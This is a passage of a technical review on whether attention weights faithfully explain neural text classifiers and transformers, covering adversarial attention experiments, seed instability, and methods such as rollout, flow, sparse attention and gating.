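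The models hardly used selective attention in the first place. Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of the learned weights, which is highest when all weights are equal, and found it above 99.8 percent of the maximum in every case. Each input had only three to seven tokens, and the scoring formula prevents any weight from being more than about 2.7 times another, so with three tokens no weight can exceed 58 percent. That limit still allows a visible preference, so the formula alone does not explain why the weights were so even.

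An attention map of these models would be almost blank, so it would not mislead anyone about which token mattered. The text classifiers are a bigger problem because, in every dataset, Jain and Wallace found inputs where one weight was high but a very different map gave the same output.

### A model trained to attend elsewhere

Wiegreffe and Pinter's most direct answer to the search over free weights was to train a complete adversarial model. It had to match the outputs of an ordinary model on every text while keeping its attention different. For each text, the training loss was

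$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the ordinary model. A larger $\lambda$ puts more pressure on the attention to differ. One set of parameters now had to produce all the maps, so the adversary could not invent a new trick for each review.

The table shows the adversaries with the best F1 among those whose average divergence was above 0.4, followed by the adversaries trained with $\lambda = 0.001$.

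| Dataset | Ordinary model, F1 | Best adversary, F1 | Its JSD | Adversary at $\lambda = 0.001$, F1 | Its JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.409 | 0.690 | 0.646 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.481 | 0.938 | 0.576 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.514 | 0.815 | 0.623 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.405 | 0.905 | 0.615 |

These figures support Jain and Wallace's argument more than the title of the reply suggests. On IMDb, one adversary classified reviews as well as the ordinary model, with a divergence of 0.405. Another reached a divergence of 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905. Moving about 96 percent of the weight to tokens that had none would produce a divergence that large. Whole models with very different maps and equal accuracy do exist. They are harder to find on Diabetes, where F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.690 as the maps moved apart, which fits Jain and Wallace's own exception.

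Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they called the extent shown by the earlier text-by-text search "a considerable exaggeration". To reach the same divergence in attention, their trained adversaries had to change the outputs more than that search did. In a review praising "brilliant and moving performances", the search moved all the attention to one arbitrary token, while the trained adversary spread substantial weight over several.

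The same experiments also produced evidence in attention's favour, because the second model's maps became very different from the first's only when training rewarded the difference. With $\lambda$ set to zero, the second model was trained only to copy the first one's outputs, with no constraint on its attention. Its maps still stayed close to the original, with an average divergence of 0.043 on IMDb and 0.098 on Diabetes.

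Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment on seven classification datasets. The largest divergence was 0.664 on AG News, with accuracy still at 96 percent, as expected for a task that does not need attention. Divergence was 0.482 on IMDb and only 0.194 on tweets about drug side effects. The method failed to produce different maps for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. In those tasks the weights depend on a question or a second sentence, and the model needs them more. Alternative maps may therefore be easy to find partly because the classification tasks involve only a single text.

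Wen and colleagues also found that the adversaries' weights still went to the hidden states that carried the most information about the output, almost as reliably as in the ordinary models. The rank correlation dropped by 0.02 to 0.09. So the adversary had changed the computation as well as the map. It seems to have moved the useful information to other positions and attended to it there, in which case its map may describe its own attention layer quite well.

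A trained adversary is a different model, so its attention map refutes the original model's map only if we assume that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. The search over free weights keeps the original encoder and output layer but uses attention weights that the model would not compute. Neither experiment produces two maps from one intact model for the same input, and no experiment could, because a trained model without random steps computes exactly one set of weights per input.

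According to Bastings and Filippova's 2020 summary of the debate, other researchers have also shown that developers can make attention weights misleading to someone who relies on them to check a model.

### Trained weights as a guide for a simpler model

If two maps are equally good explanations, they should be equally useful for finding the words that matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this with a simple network that processes each token separately, without context. In both training and testing, they made it average its token outputs using weights from outside the network. For comparison, they also let the network learn its own weights. The adversarial weights came from the models trained with $\lambda = 0.001$.

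| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The weights from the ordinary BiLSTM worked best on three datasets and practically tied for best on Anaemia. They also beat the weights that the simple network had learned itself. The adversarial weights were worse than uniform ones on IMDb and SST. Yet the adversary that produced the IMDb weights had an F1 of 0.905 when it used them itself. Its encoder could evidently make the attended positions informative, even though the words at those positions were of little use on their own.

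Anaemia is the exception. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to records with a few telltale tokens that are hard for an adversary to avoid. Consistent with this, the adversary's attention maps for Anaemia differed less from the original.

This is the best evidence for attention in the exchange. It shows that the learned weights are not arbitrary and that the alternatives don't work as well, which contradicts the second premise if a map is meant to identify informative words. It doesn't show that the original model relied on those words, because the test measures how useful they are to another network. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe the measure as independent of the model.

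The guide weights could also carry information beyond the location of good evidence. The BiLSTM processes the entire text before assigning them, so it could in principle encode its prediction in the choice of words, much as a rationale selector can encode a label by selecting punctuation marks. With the BiLSTM's weights, the context-free network scored 0.905 on IMDb, slightly above the BiLSTM's own 0.902. Good word selection could explain this result, but the experiment did not rule out that the weights also encoded the prediction.

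### How much attention varies between training runs

Training begins with random parameters, so two runs of the same program produce different models. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that judging an adversarial attention map requires knowing how much maps vary between ordinary training runs. They therefore trained eight models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run.

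On SST, the maps hardly changed between seeds, so an adversary that changes them drastically has done something unusual. This supports Jain and Wallace's claim that the weights can be manipulated. On Diabetes, the maps for patients without the disease already differed widely between seeds, and Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the adversarial maps for those patients were less impressive. But the variation between seeds is also evidence against treating the maps as explanations. The maps for the same patient differ even though each seed gives a complete model that nobody tried to manipulate, so the objection about free weights does not apply.

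Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, studied this on a larger scale. They trained BiLSTM and convolutional classifiers with ten seeds each on most of Jain and Wallace's datasets, and used 100 seeds for some. They usually compared the top 20 percent of tokens by importance, which is about 36 words in an average IMDb review. On average, 40 to 60 percent of the most important tokens differed between seeds. Diabetes was the least stable dataset and SST one of the most stable, in line with the eight-seed test.

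Gradients and LIME varied between seeds in much the same way, so this instability is not peculiar to attention. Madhyastha and Jain reduced it by averaging the model's parameters over the course of training. This made attention, gradients and LIME all more consistent, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly on most datasets.

Models that make the same prediction may rely on different features. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks, none with attention layers, on tabular data and images. They varied the starting parameters, the order of the training data or which neurons were randomly switched off, one at a time. For pairs of models that gave an input the same label, they compared four kinds of importance score, including integrated gradients and LRP. Equally accurate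 models often associated the same prediction with different features. On tabular data, different starting parameters generally caused the most disagreement.

Apicella and colleagues caution that importance scores do not establish what happens inside a network. But if the models rely on different evidence, faithful maps of them should differ. Instability between seeds would then make it harder to learn about the data, and would matter less for explaining a particular model, as with the rankings of correlated words discussed earlier.

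Attention also varies between runs in transformers. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style language models 50 times for most designs and five times for the largest. They matched each attention head with the most similar head in the same layer of another run and measured the similarity of their weights, where 1 means identical. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Similarity was lower with longer prompts. These figures tend to overstate similarity because the procedure always picks the best match.

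Bali and colleagues also compared the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. It was more stable than the heads that feed into it, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because the similarity measures differed. They suggest this stability is one reason separate runs give similar outputs despite different attention patterns. Training with AdamW, a common optimiser that keeps parameters from growing too large, made attention heads in the deeper models considerably more stable with almost no loss in performance.

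### Must an explanation be unique?

Variation between seeds is a different problem from the one in Jain and Wallace's third premise, where conflicting explanations fit the same prediction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists the two as separate failures, using "estimation error" for variation across seeds and "non-identifiability" for cases where incompatible explanations fit a system equally well.

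Non-identifiability also affects explanations based on circuits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several different circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) builds on this work and argues that evidence about circuits is not robust to reasonable changes in the analysis method.

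If an explanation had to be the only one that fits, attention maps would fail, and so would much of the research meant to improve on them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* mentions a more pragmatic standard, on which an explanation need only predict a network's behaviour or help people to change it. By that standard, an attention map that did either would count as an explanation even if a rival explanation also fit.

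### Which premise fails

There is strong evidence for the first premise, that very different attention weights can give nearly the same output, when a BiLSTM classifies single texts. The evidence is weaker for positive Diabetes cases, and trained adversaries did not produce such weights for question answering. The premise's implications depend on what one means by an explanation.

If an explanation only has to show how the attention layer combined the hidden states, the second premise is false, because the layer used the trained weights and not the alternatives.

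If a plausible reconstruction is enough, the third premise fails, since two reconstructions can both be plausible. The second premise is also doubtful, because few people would find "was" as convincing a reason as "waste".

The third premise is reasonable if an explanation must identify which words are responsible for the output, which is Jain and Wallace's stricter sense. A map that gives nearly all the responsibility to "waste" conflicts with one that gives it to "was". The second premise is still the weak point, because the freely chosen weights do not come from the model and the trained adversaries are other models. These experiments therefore do not support the full conclusion that the original map explains nothing.

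Jain and Wallace also draw a narrower conclusion, which needs only the first premise and which none of the four tests overturns. If the output would have been the same with attention almost anywhere else, we can't say that the model made its prediction *because* it attended to "waste". They proposed reporting, for each input, how far the weights can move before the output changes. A map whose weights can diverge by 0.13, like the one for the toy review, deserves more trust than one whose weights can diverge by 0.69.

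Even this conclusion concerns only the attention weights, not how much each word matters to the prediction. Jain and Wallace's alternative maps don't change the text or the hidden states, so the prediction may still depend heavily on the word "waste" through the hidden states at other positions, including "was".

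## Why attention weights and token importance come apart, and attempts to bring them together

For two separate reasons, an attention map can mislead readers about which tokens mattered. The attention weight on a hidden state differs from that state's contribution to the output, and the hidden state at a position differs from the token there. Researchers have measured both gaps and redesigned models to close them.

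### Weight and contribution

In the standard classifier, position $t$ adds $\alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)$ to the output score, and the attention weight $\alpha_t$ is only one factor in that product. The weight is never negative, so it cannot show whether a state counts for or against a class. A heavily weighted state also adds almost nothing if $\theta \cdot h_t$ is close to zero. In the toy review "a dull film", "film" has half the attention weight of "dull" (0.3 versus 0.6) but contributes only an eighth as much to the score (−0.15 versus −1.20).

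How much the attention weights matter depends on how far the output scores differ, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest score. Suppose the BiLSTM has carried "dull" into all three hidden states of the toy review, so that their scores are −1.2, −1.4 and −1.3 instead of 0.5, −2 and −0.5. The attention weights and the prediction stay the same, but changing the weights can now move the average only between −1.4 and −1.2, rather than between −2 and 0.5.

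| Output scores | Probability of a positive review | After swapping the weights of "a" and "dull" | Range over all possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, −2, −0.5 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.12–0.62 |
| −1.2, −1.4, −1.3 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.20–0.23 |

A reader would see the same attention map for both models. In the model with mixing, "dull" may still determine the prediction, but its influence is spread across every position, so it hardly matters which position the attention layer attends to.

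*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) found that attention weights in models that detect faked speech did not always reflect contribution. For replayed recordings, attention correlated with the measured effect of interventions (0.62), but for synthetic speech the correlation was −0.28 and not statistically significant. On synthetic speech, the model consistently attended to a branch of handcrafted features even though removing that branch lowered its error, so the stability of the weights did not show that they were faithful.

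### What gradients and LIME include

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived formulas that show what attention weights leave out. Their model has a single attention layer with several heads and no recurrent encoder. The query comes from a special classification token, and a linear layer produces the output. Each attended vector depends only on one token and its position, so any difference between attention-based and post-hoc explanations comes from how they treat weights and contributions, not from mixing of information between tokens.

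For one head, let $u_t$ be the output score of position $t$ and $f = \sum_s \alpha_s u_s$ the model's output. The gradient with respect to the token's embedding $e_t$ is exactly

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\, W_v^\top w + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\,(u_t - f)\, W_k^\top q,$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ produce the values and keys, $w$ is the output layer's vector, $q$ is the query and $d$ is its length. With several heads, the gradients are averages of this expression. The term with $W_v$ is the effect of changing what the token supplies while its weight stays fixed. The term with $W_k$ is the effect of changing how much attention it receives.

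The factor $\alpha_t(u_t - f)$ can have the opposite sign from the token's contribution. With the original toy scores, it is 0.18 for "a", −0.42 for "dull" and 0.24 for "film". Slightly more attention to "film" would make the review seem more positive, even though "film" contributes −0.15, because the extra weight would come largely from "dull".

Both terms contain $\alpha_t$, but the gradient also contains $w$, which provides the sign that attention lacks. In this model, gradient times input includes the contribution $\alpha_t u_t$ as a term.

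For text, LIME makes its altered copies by replacing random words with an unknown-word marker. For one head and a text without repeated words, Lopardo and colleagues show that its coefficient for the word at position $t$ is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\,(\alpha_t u_t - \alpha'_t u'_t),$$

where $\alpha'_t$ and $u'_t$ are the marker's weight and score at that position in a text made up entirely of markers. LIME therefore compares a word's contribution with the marker's. A word gets a coefficient near zero if the two are similar, however much attention it receives.

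The gradient formula is exact, but the LIME formula assumes a long text, many altered copies of it, and limits on the size of the value vectors and on the unnormalised attention weights. The LIME formula still closely matched LIME's output on a negative review with 99 tokens and 71 distinct words. In another review, every method identified "questionable" as important, but only LIME and gradient times input marked it as negative. Only attention ranked "popular" highest.

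Lopardo and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods can provide more useful insights than attention weights. The formulas support this where the sign of a word's effect matters. They do not show that either gradients or LIME is the right explanation, since the two also differ from each other. In a simple classifier, multiplying each word's attention weight by its output score gives the word's contribution. *Contribution Weights* (2026) makes a similar correction for transformers, where raw attention weights were the least faithful of the attention-based measures it compared.

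### Evidence that mixing is a cause

If mixing makes attention weights matter less, models with less mixing should be more sensitive to them. Serrano and Smith tested this by varying the encoder in their erasure experiments. Recurrent encoders could carry information across the whole text, convolutional encoders combined each word only with the two nearest words on either side, and some models had no encoder.

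Among models that attended over words, those with convolutional encoders changed their decisions after losing a much smaller share of the hidden states than those with recurrent encoders. Models without an encoder changed theirs after losing an even smaller share. Mixing between the hidden states may explain the difference. In the toy example, when mixing makes all three scores negative, the decision stays negative as long as any one state remains. With the original scores, erasing "dull" and "film" reverses the decision.

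Models without an encoder were 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate than the recurrent ones, and even erasing states in random order usually changed their decisions sooner. Some of the difference between the two kinds of model may therefore arise because decisions are easier to change in models without an encoder. But that alone would not explain why the gap between attention and gradients closed in those models.

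*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) proves that training a one-layer classifier without a recurrent encoder leads its attention to select the tokens most correlated with the labels. This explains why attention can find informative words when no encoder mixes information between them. The result concerns correlations in the training data, so it does not show how much each word contributed to a particular prediction.

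In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) found further evidence by adding layers to a BiLSTM, which gives it more opportunities to mix information between tokens. F1 on IMDb was about 88 at each depth, and shuffling the attention weights lowered it by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. They describe these experiments as preliminary.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, measured how much each hidden state mixes information from different input words. They used gradients to estimate each word's influence on each state, then calculated the entropy of that influence on a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (every word has equal influence). The average for a BiLSTM was 0.71 on IMDb and 0.93 on SST. In a 179-word review, the entropy would be 0.71 if about 40 words influenced a state equally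 and the rest had no influence.

They also repeated Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training on IMDb and added a version that kept the original model's parameters fixed. Both versions reached a divergence of 0.67, but accuracy fell to 76 percent with fixed parameters and stayed at 90 percent with full training, which suggests that the fully trained encoder had moved information between positions.

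*Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (2020) proposes another cause besides mixing. It argues that attention weights can themselves carry information, which later layers use in addition to the content of the highlighted parts, and it calls these patterns combinatorial shortcuts. For example, a model could signal a negative review by attending to commas, as a rationale selector could. This could happen even if every hidden state represented only its own token, so removing the mixing would not rule it out.

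### LSTMs with more varied hidden states

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, tried to make attention more faithful by making the hidden states less alike. They measured similarity by conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the states:

$$\text{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \cos(h_t, \bar{h}), \qquad \bar{h} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t.$$

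A conicity of 1 means that all the states point in the same direction. If $n$ states of equal length are at right angles to one another, conicity is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.07 for 179 states. Across the datasets tested, ordinary LSTMs had conicities from 0.43 to 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions. When the states lie in a narrow cone, every weighted average of them lies in the same cone, so very different attention weights can give similar outputs.

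Conicity is an imperfect measure of this problem because it ignores how the output layer uses the states. The states $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a conicity of 0.995, but an output vector of $(0, 2)$ gives them opposite scores of 2 and −2. Conicity also fits the earlier results only loosely. It was 0.77 on 20 Newsgroups, where Jain and Wallace found very poor agreement between attention and gradients. But CNN articles had worse agreement than IMDb despite a lower conicity (0.45 versus 0.69).

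Attention also often fell on punctuation. In Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0 percent of tokens but received 28.6 percent of the attention. In Amazon reviews, the figures were 10.5 and 34.0 percent. Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that the hidden state at a punctuation mark may summarise its context. If so, a high attention weight may correctly point to a useful hidden state even though the token highlighted on the attention map is uninformative.

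They built two alternatives to the ordinary LSTM. The orthogonal LSTM removes from each new state $\hat{h}_t$ the part that points in the same direction as the sum $m_t$ of the earlier states:

$$h_t = \hat{h}_t - \frac{\hat{h}_t \cdot m_t}{m_t \cdot m_t}\, m_t.$$

If the earlier states sum to $(2, 0)$ and the new state is $(3, 4)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. The diversity LSTM keeps the usual equations but adds a conicity penalty to the training loss. The table gives accuracy in percent, with conicity in brackets, and includes a model that processes each word without context.

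| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | No context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 89.49 (0.69) | 88.54 (0.08) | 88.71 (0.18) | 88.29 |
| SST | 81.79 (0.68) | 79.95 (0.20) | 80.05 (0.28) | 80.05 |
| Yelp | 95.60 (0.53) | 95.40 (0.06) | 96.00 (0.18) | 92.85 |
| Diabetes | 92.31 (0.61) | 91.99 (0.08) | 87.05 (0.12) | 85.39 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 63.07 (0.45) | 58.19 (0.06) | 54.30 (0.07) | 37.40 |

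The small loss of accuracy on IMDb is less impressive because the model without context did almost as well there, and on SST it matched or beat both alternatives. For such tasks, a developer could leave out the recurrent encoder. The alternatives are more useful for tasks that need context, such as question answering, but they also lost the most accuracy on CNN articles.

Hidden states with low conicity can still mix information from different tokens, because the penalty makes the states differ from one another without making each state represent its own token. On a set of simple questions such as "Where is Sandra?", the diversity LSTM answered every question correctly, while the model without context scored 42 percent. The state at "garden" therefore almost certainly had to carry information about who went there.

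Attention in the new models still did better on most tests. Erasing hidden states in order of attention changed decisions sooner, and shuffling the weights changed the outputs much more. Both tests concern hidden states. For evidence about words, Mohankumar and colleagues trained a separate program to find short rationales that still let each model predict accurately. On IMDb, the share of attention on the rationale rose from 47 to 76 percent with the diversity LSTM, even though the rationale was shorter. On Amazon reviews it rose only from 35 to 40 percent, while the rationale grew from 16 to 24 percent of the text, so attention became less concentrated on the rationale relative to its length.

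Agreement with gradients also improved on average. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp, but it fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI. In Yelp reviews, the share of attention on punctuation dropped to 3.1 percent.

Fifteen computer science graduates then compared attention maps from the ordinary and diversity LSTMs on 200 examples from each of four datasets. They preferred the diversity LSTM's map for 62 percent of SNLI examples, 72 percent of Yelp reviews, 88 percent of question pairs and 99 percent of the simple questions. These judgements measure plausibility, which the shift away from punctuation would probably improve whether or not the maps became more faithful.

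### Training hidden states to retain their words

Tutek and Šnajder addressed the link between a hidden state and its token more directly. They argued that a classifier has no reason to preserve each word in its hidden state, since training rewards only the correct label. They tried several ways to preserve it. One appends the word's embedding to the state, and another adds the embedding to it. A third, called tying, penalises the squared distance between the two:

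$$\frac{\delta}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \|h_t - e_t\|^2,$$

where $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They also trained some models to predict hidden words as well as the label. The table shows F1 with additive attention and how many points it fell when they shuffled the trained weights.

| Model | IMDb, F1 | Fall after shuffling | SST, F1 | Fall after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 88.3 | 13.4 | 84.2 | 5.0 |
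| Embedding appended | 88.3 | 14.0 | 83.7 | 4.7 |
| Tying | 87.1 | 43.3 | 83.5 | 18.0 |
| Predicting hidden words | 87.5 | 26.5 | 82.8 | 15.6 |

Appending the embedding made almost no difference, probably because the output layer can ignore it. Adding the embedding to the state made similarly little difference, even though it raised the estimated mutual information between states and words on SST from 2.32 to 5.06. Tying gave a slightly lower estimate, 4.87, but changed the results of shuffling much more. A hidden state can therefore retain information about its word without the prediction relying on that information.

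To see why tying worked better, Tutek and Šnajder calculated the prediction each hidden state would produce if it received all the attention. In the ordinary model, most states gave nearly the same probability as the full prediction, as in the toy example with mixing. On AG News, the average probability was 0.89, and tying reduced it to 0.62. With tying, most neutral words had little effect on the decision, so where attention went mattered more.

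This makes the weights matter more to the prediction, but it does not fully test whether they identify the right words. Tutek and Šnajder acknowledge that their method is not foolproof and call for tests on texts in which people have marked the relevant words. They studied only the classification of single texts, where models can often do without much context, so keeping hidden states close to their own words may reduce accuracy more in question answering.

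### Sparse and stable attention

Some researchers have tried to improve the attention weights without changing the encoder. Softmax gives every position some weight, but an alternative called sparsemax can give a position exactly zero. It chooses the non-negative weights summing to 1 that are closest to the raw scores. For the toy review's raw scores of 0, 1.79 and 1.10, softmax gives weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, while sparsemax gives 0, 0.85 and 0.15, which simplifies the map by removing "a" from it.

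Meister and colleagues tested whether it is also more faithful. The table shows Kendall's tau between a BiLSTM's attention weights and gradient-based importance, for input words and hidden states.

| Dataset | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Hidden states, softmax | Hidden states, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
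| SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Sparse attention weights agreed almost perfectly with the importance of hidden states, partly because a state with zero weight adds nothing to the average. Agreement with word importance improved clearly only on SST, and it fell on all three datasets when the encoder was a small transformer. On IMDb, it also tended to fall as the researchers made attention sparser. They suggest that sparsity may lead the encoder to spread information across more hidden states. They also mention a contrary result from Treviso and Martins, who found that sparse attention made their explanation method more useful.

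Later work applies sparsity inside large models. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes the attention of trained transformers sparser without increasing their loss. The circuits for particular tasks then involve fewer heads and connections. The paper warns against treating these circuits as complete explanations.

*SEAT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) aims for stability instead. It replaces the attention weights with new ones that meet three conditions: the predictions must stay close to the original ones, the most heavily weighted tokens must largely stay the same, and small changes to the new weights must not change the prediction much. With a BiLSTM on SST, a small disturbance to a word's embedding changed the output about 1/24 as much as with ordinary attention, while F1 fell only slightly, from 0.809 to 0.802. SEAT also scored better than ordinary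 attention on comprehensiveness for every model and dataset reported.

The condition on the most heavily weighted tokens limits which errors SEAT can correct. If ordinary attention wrongly ranks a full stop first, SEAT should usually keep it near the top. The stability condition can also conflict with faithfulness. Hu and colleagues describe the ideal as a prediction that stays the same however much the attention weights change, but then the weights would have no influence on the prediction. Tutek and Šnajder wanted the opposite, a model whose predictions change when its attention weights do. The two aims are compatible only if predictions stay stable under small changes to the weights and still respond to large ones.

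### Learning what may reach the prediction

Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, proposed a separate control over how much of each attended item reaches the prediction. Their method, Warrant, multiplies each weighted value by a gate $g_t$ before adding the values together:

$$c = \sum_t g_t\, \alpha_t\, v_t, \qquad 0.05 \le g_t \le 1.$$

A small network, trained on the same prediction loss as the rest of the model, computes the gate from the query and the item. Attention can lower the weight on one position only by raising it elsewhere, but the products $g_t\alpha_t$ do not have to sum to 1, so Warrant can reduce the total. In the toy review, gates of 0.2, 1 and 0.2 would turn the weights into 0.02, 0.6 and 0.06, which sum to 0.68.

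Yu and Ha examined the five most attended items in each example, using models for five kinds of task. They removed every possible combination of these items and calculated each item's average effect on prediction quality. The correlation between an item's attention and this effect ranged from −0.083 to 0.094. The most attended item made the prediction worse in 44 to 54 percent of examples, depending on the task.

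These results are weaker evidence against attention as an explanation than they appear. Yu and Ha measured whether an item helped the model reach the correct answer, but a faithful explanation should also identify items that led the model to a wrong one. Usefulness can be negative and attention weights cannot, so if harmful and helpful items are about equally common, the correlation between the two can be near zero even when attention tracks the size of the effects perfectly.

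The clearest evidence for the gates comes from HotpotQA, where the model had to select the sentences that support an answer. Without gates, attention weights were slightly higher on average for irrelevant sentences than for supporting ones. The gates averaged 0.89 for supporting sentences, compared with 0.51 for irrelevant sentences chosen to be difficult and 0.47 for random ones. The ranking score rose only from 0.911 to 0.914, a smaller change than the variation between training runs.

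Warrant also adds a connection between the attended items and the prediction. Yu and Ha separated its effect from that of the gates by training models with every gate fixed at 1. Warrant beat the original model in 27 of 32 comparisons, but much of the improvement came from the connection. For predicting links in changing networks, the connection raised the average AUC by 0.0259 and the gates added only 0.0002.

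As an explanation, the product $g_t\alpha_t$ may separate evidence from distractions better than attention alone, but it still lacks a sign. How to interpret each factor is also unclear, because a weight of 0.6 with a gate of 0.5 passes on as much as a weight of 0.3 with a gate of 1. Yu and Ha acknowledge that training does not guarantee each factor a distinct meaning. The gates also act on hidden states in which the encoder has already mixed each word with its context, so they cannot separate the two.

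## Attention in transformers and large language models

A BiLSTM classifier produces one attention map per text, but a transformer produces one for every head in every layer. LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small language model, has 28 layers with 24 heads each, so it computes 672 sets of attention weights for every token it reads or writes. Anyone who wants to show a single map must pick one head or average many, and different choices can highlight different words.

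Only the first layer of a transformer applies its attention weights to vectors that each represent a single token. Later layers average vectors that already combine information from several tokens. Residual connections also pass information to the next layer without applying attention weights to it.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT, an encoder with 12 layers of 12 heads. They used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to the vector at each position. The token at the same position contributed a median of 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last. In the last two layers, some other token was the largest contributor at 30 percent of positions. Although most of a last-layer vector's content typically came from other tokens, a linear map could identify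 the original token from that vector 93 percent of the time, choosing among the tokens of the same text.

### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back through all the layers to the input tokens. Both start by averaging the heads in each layer, which gives a matrix $W$ with one row of weights per position. To allow for the residual connection, they mix it equally with the identity matrix $I$, in which every position gives itself a weight of 1:

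$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I.$$

Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes along a connection. The strength of a path from the output down to an input token is the product of the weights along it, and the token's score is the sum over all paths. Multiplying the matrices layer by layer gives every score at once:

$$\tilde{A}_1 = A_1, \qquad \tilde{A}_l = A_l\,\tilde{A}_{l-1}.$$

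Attention flow treats attention weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest connection allows, and a token's score is the largest total that could flow between it and the output. Many paths in a deep network share connections, so a maximum-flow algorithm must keep the total flow through each connection within its capacity.

Suppose a two-layer transformer reads "a dull film" and makes its prediction from the vector at "film". The adjusted weights are:

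| Position | Weight on "a" | Weight on "dull" | Weight on "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, "a" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| First layer, "dull" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| First layer, "film" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second layer, "film" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Three paths lead from the output to the input token "dull", one through each position in the first layer. Rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds the products, which gives $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.49$. Flow adds the smaller weight from each path, which gives $0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.7$. The next table compares both with the second layer's weights before the residual adjustment.

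| Token | Second layer alone | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| dull | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.7 |
| film | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.7 |

The second layer's attention map gives "film" by far the most weight because it cannot show that the vector at that position already contains information from "dull". Rollout ranks "dull" first, and flow gives the two words equal scores. Abnar and Zuidema's maps from real models differed in a similar way, with rollout more focused and flow spread over a set of important tokens.

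They tested both methods on a six-layer encoder that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence was singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word marker and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the average rank correlation between that change and each kind of attention when the tracing starts from a given layer.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
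|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Rollout and flow did much better than raw attention at the last layer. However, the raw weights of the first layer did almost as well, at 0.69, presumably because that layer attends to vectors that have not yet been mixed. Both methods were also less successful with DistilBERT on film-review sentences, where the correlation with gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, compared with 0.09 for raw attention.

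Neither method takes account of what the attended vectors contain or how the feed-forward layers change them, and both assume that the residual connection always supplies exactly half of each layer's output. Rollout is a better approximation for the transformer in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (Zhang and von Delft, 2025), which omits the feed-forward and normalisation layers between attention blocks so that information passes through the stack almost linearly. The model sorted snapshots of simulated electrons nearly as well as a conventional design, but it had only two attention blocks and a vocabulary of four tokens.

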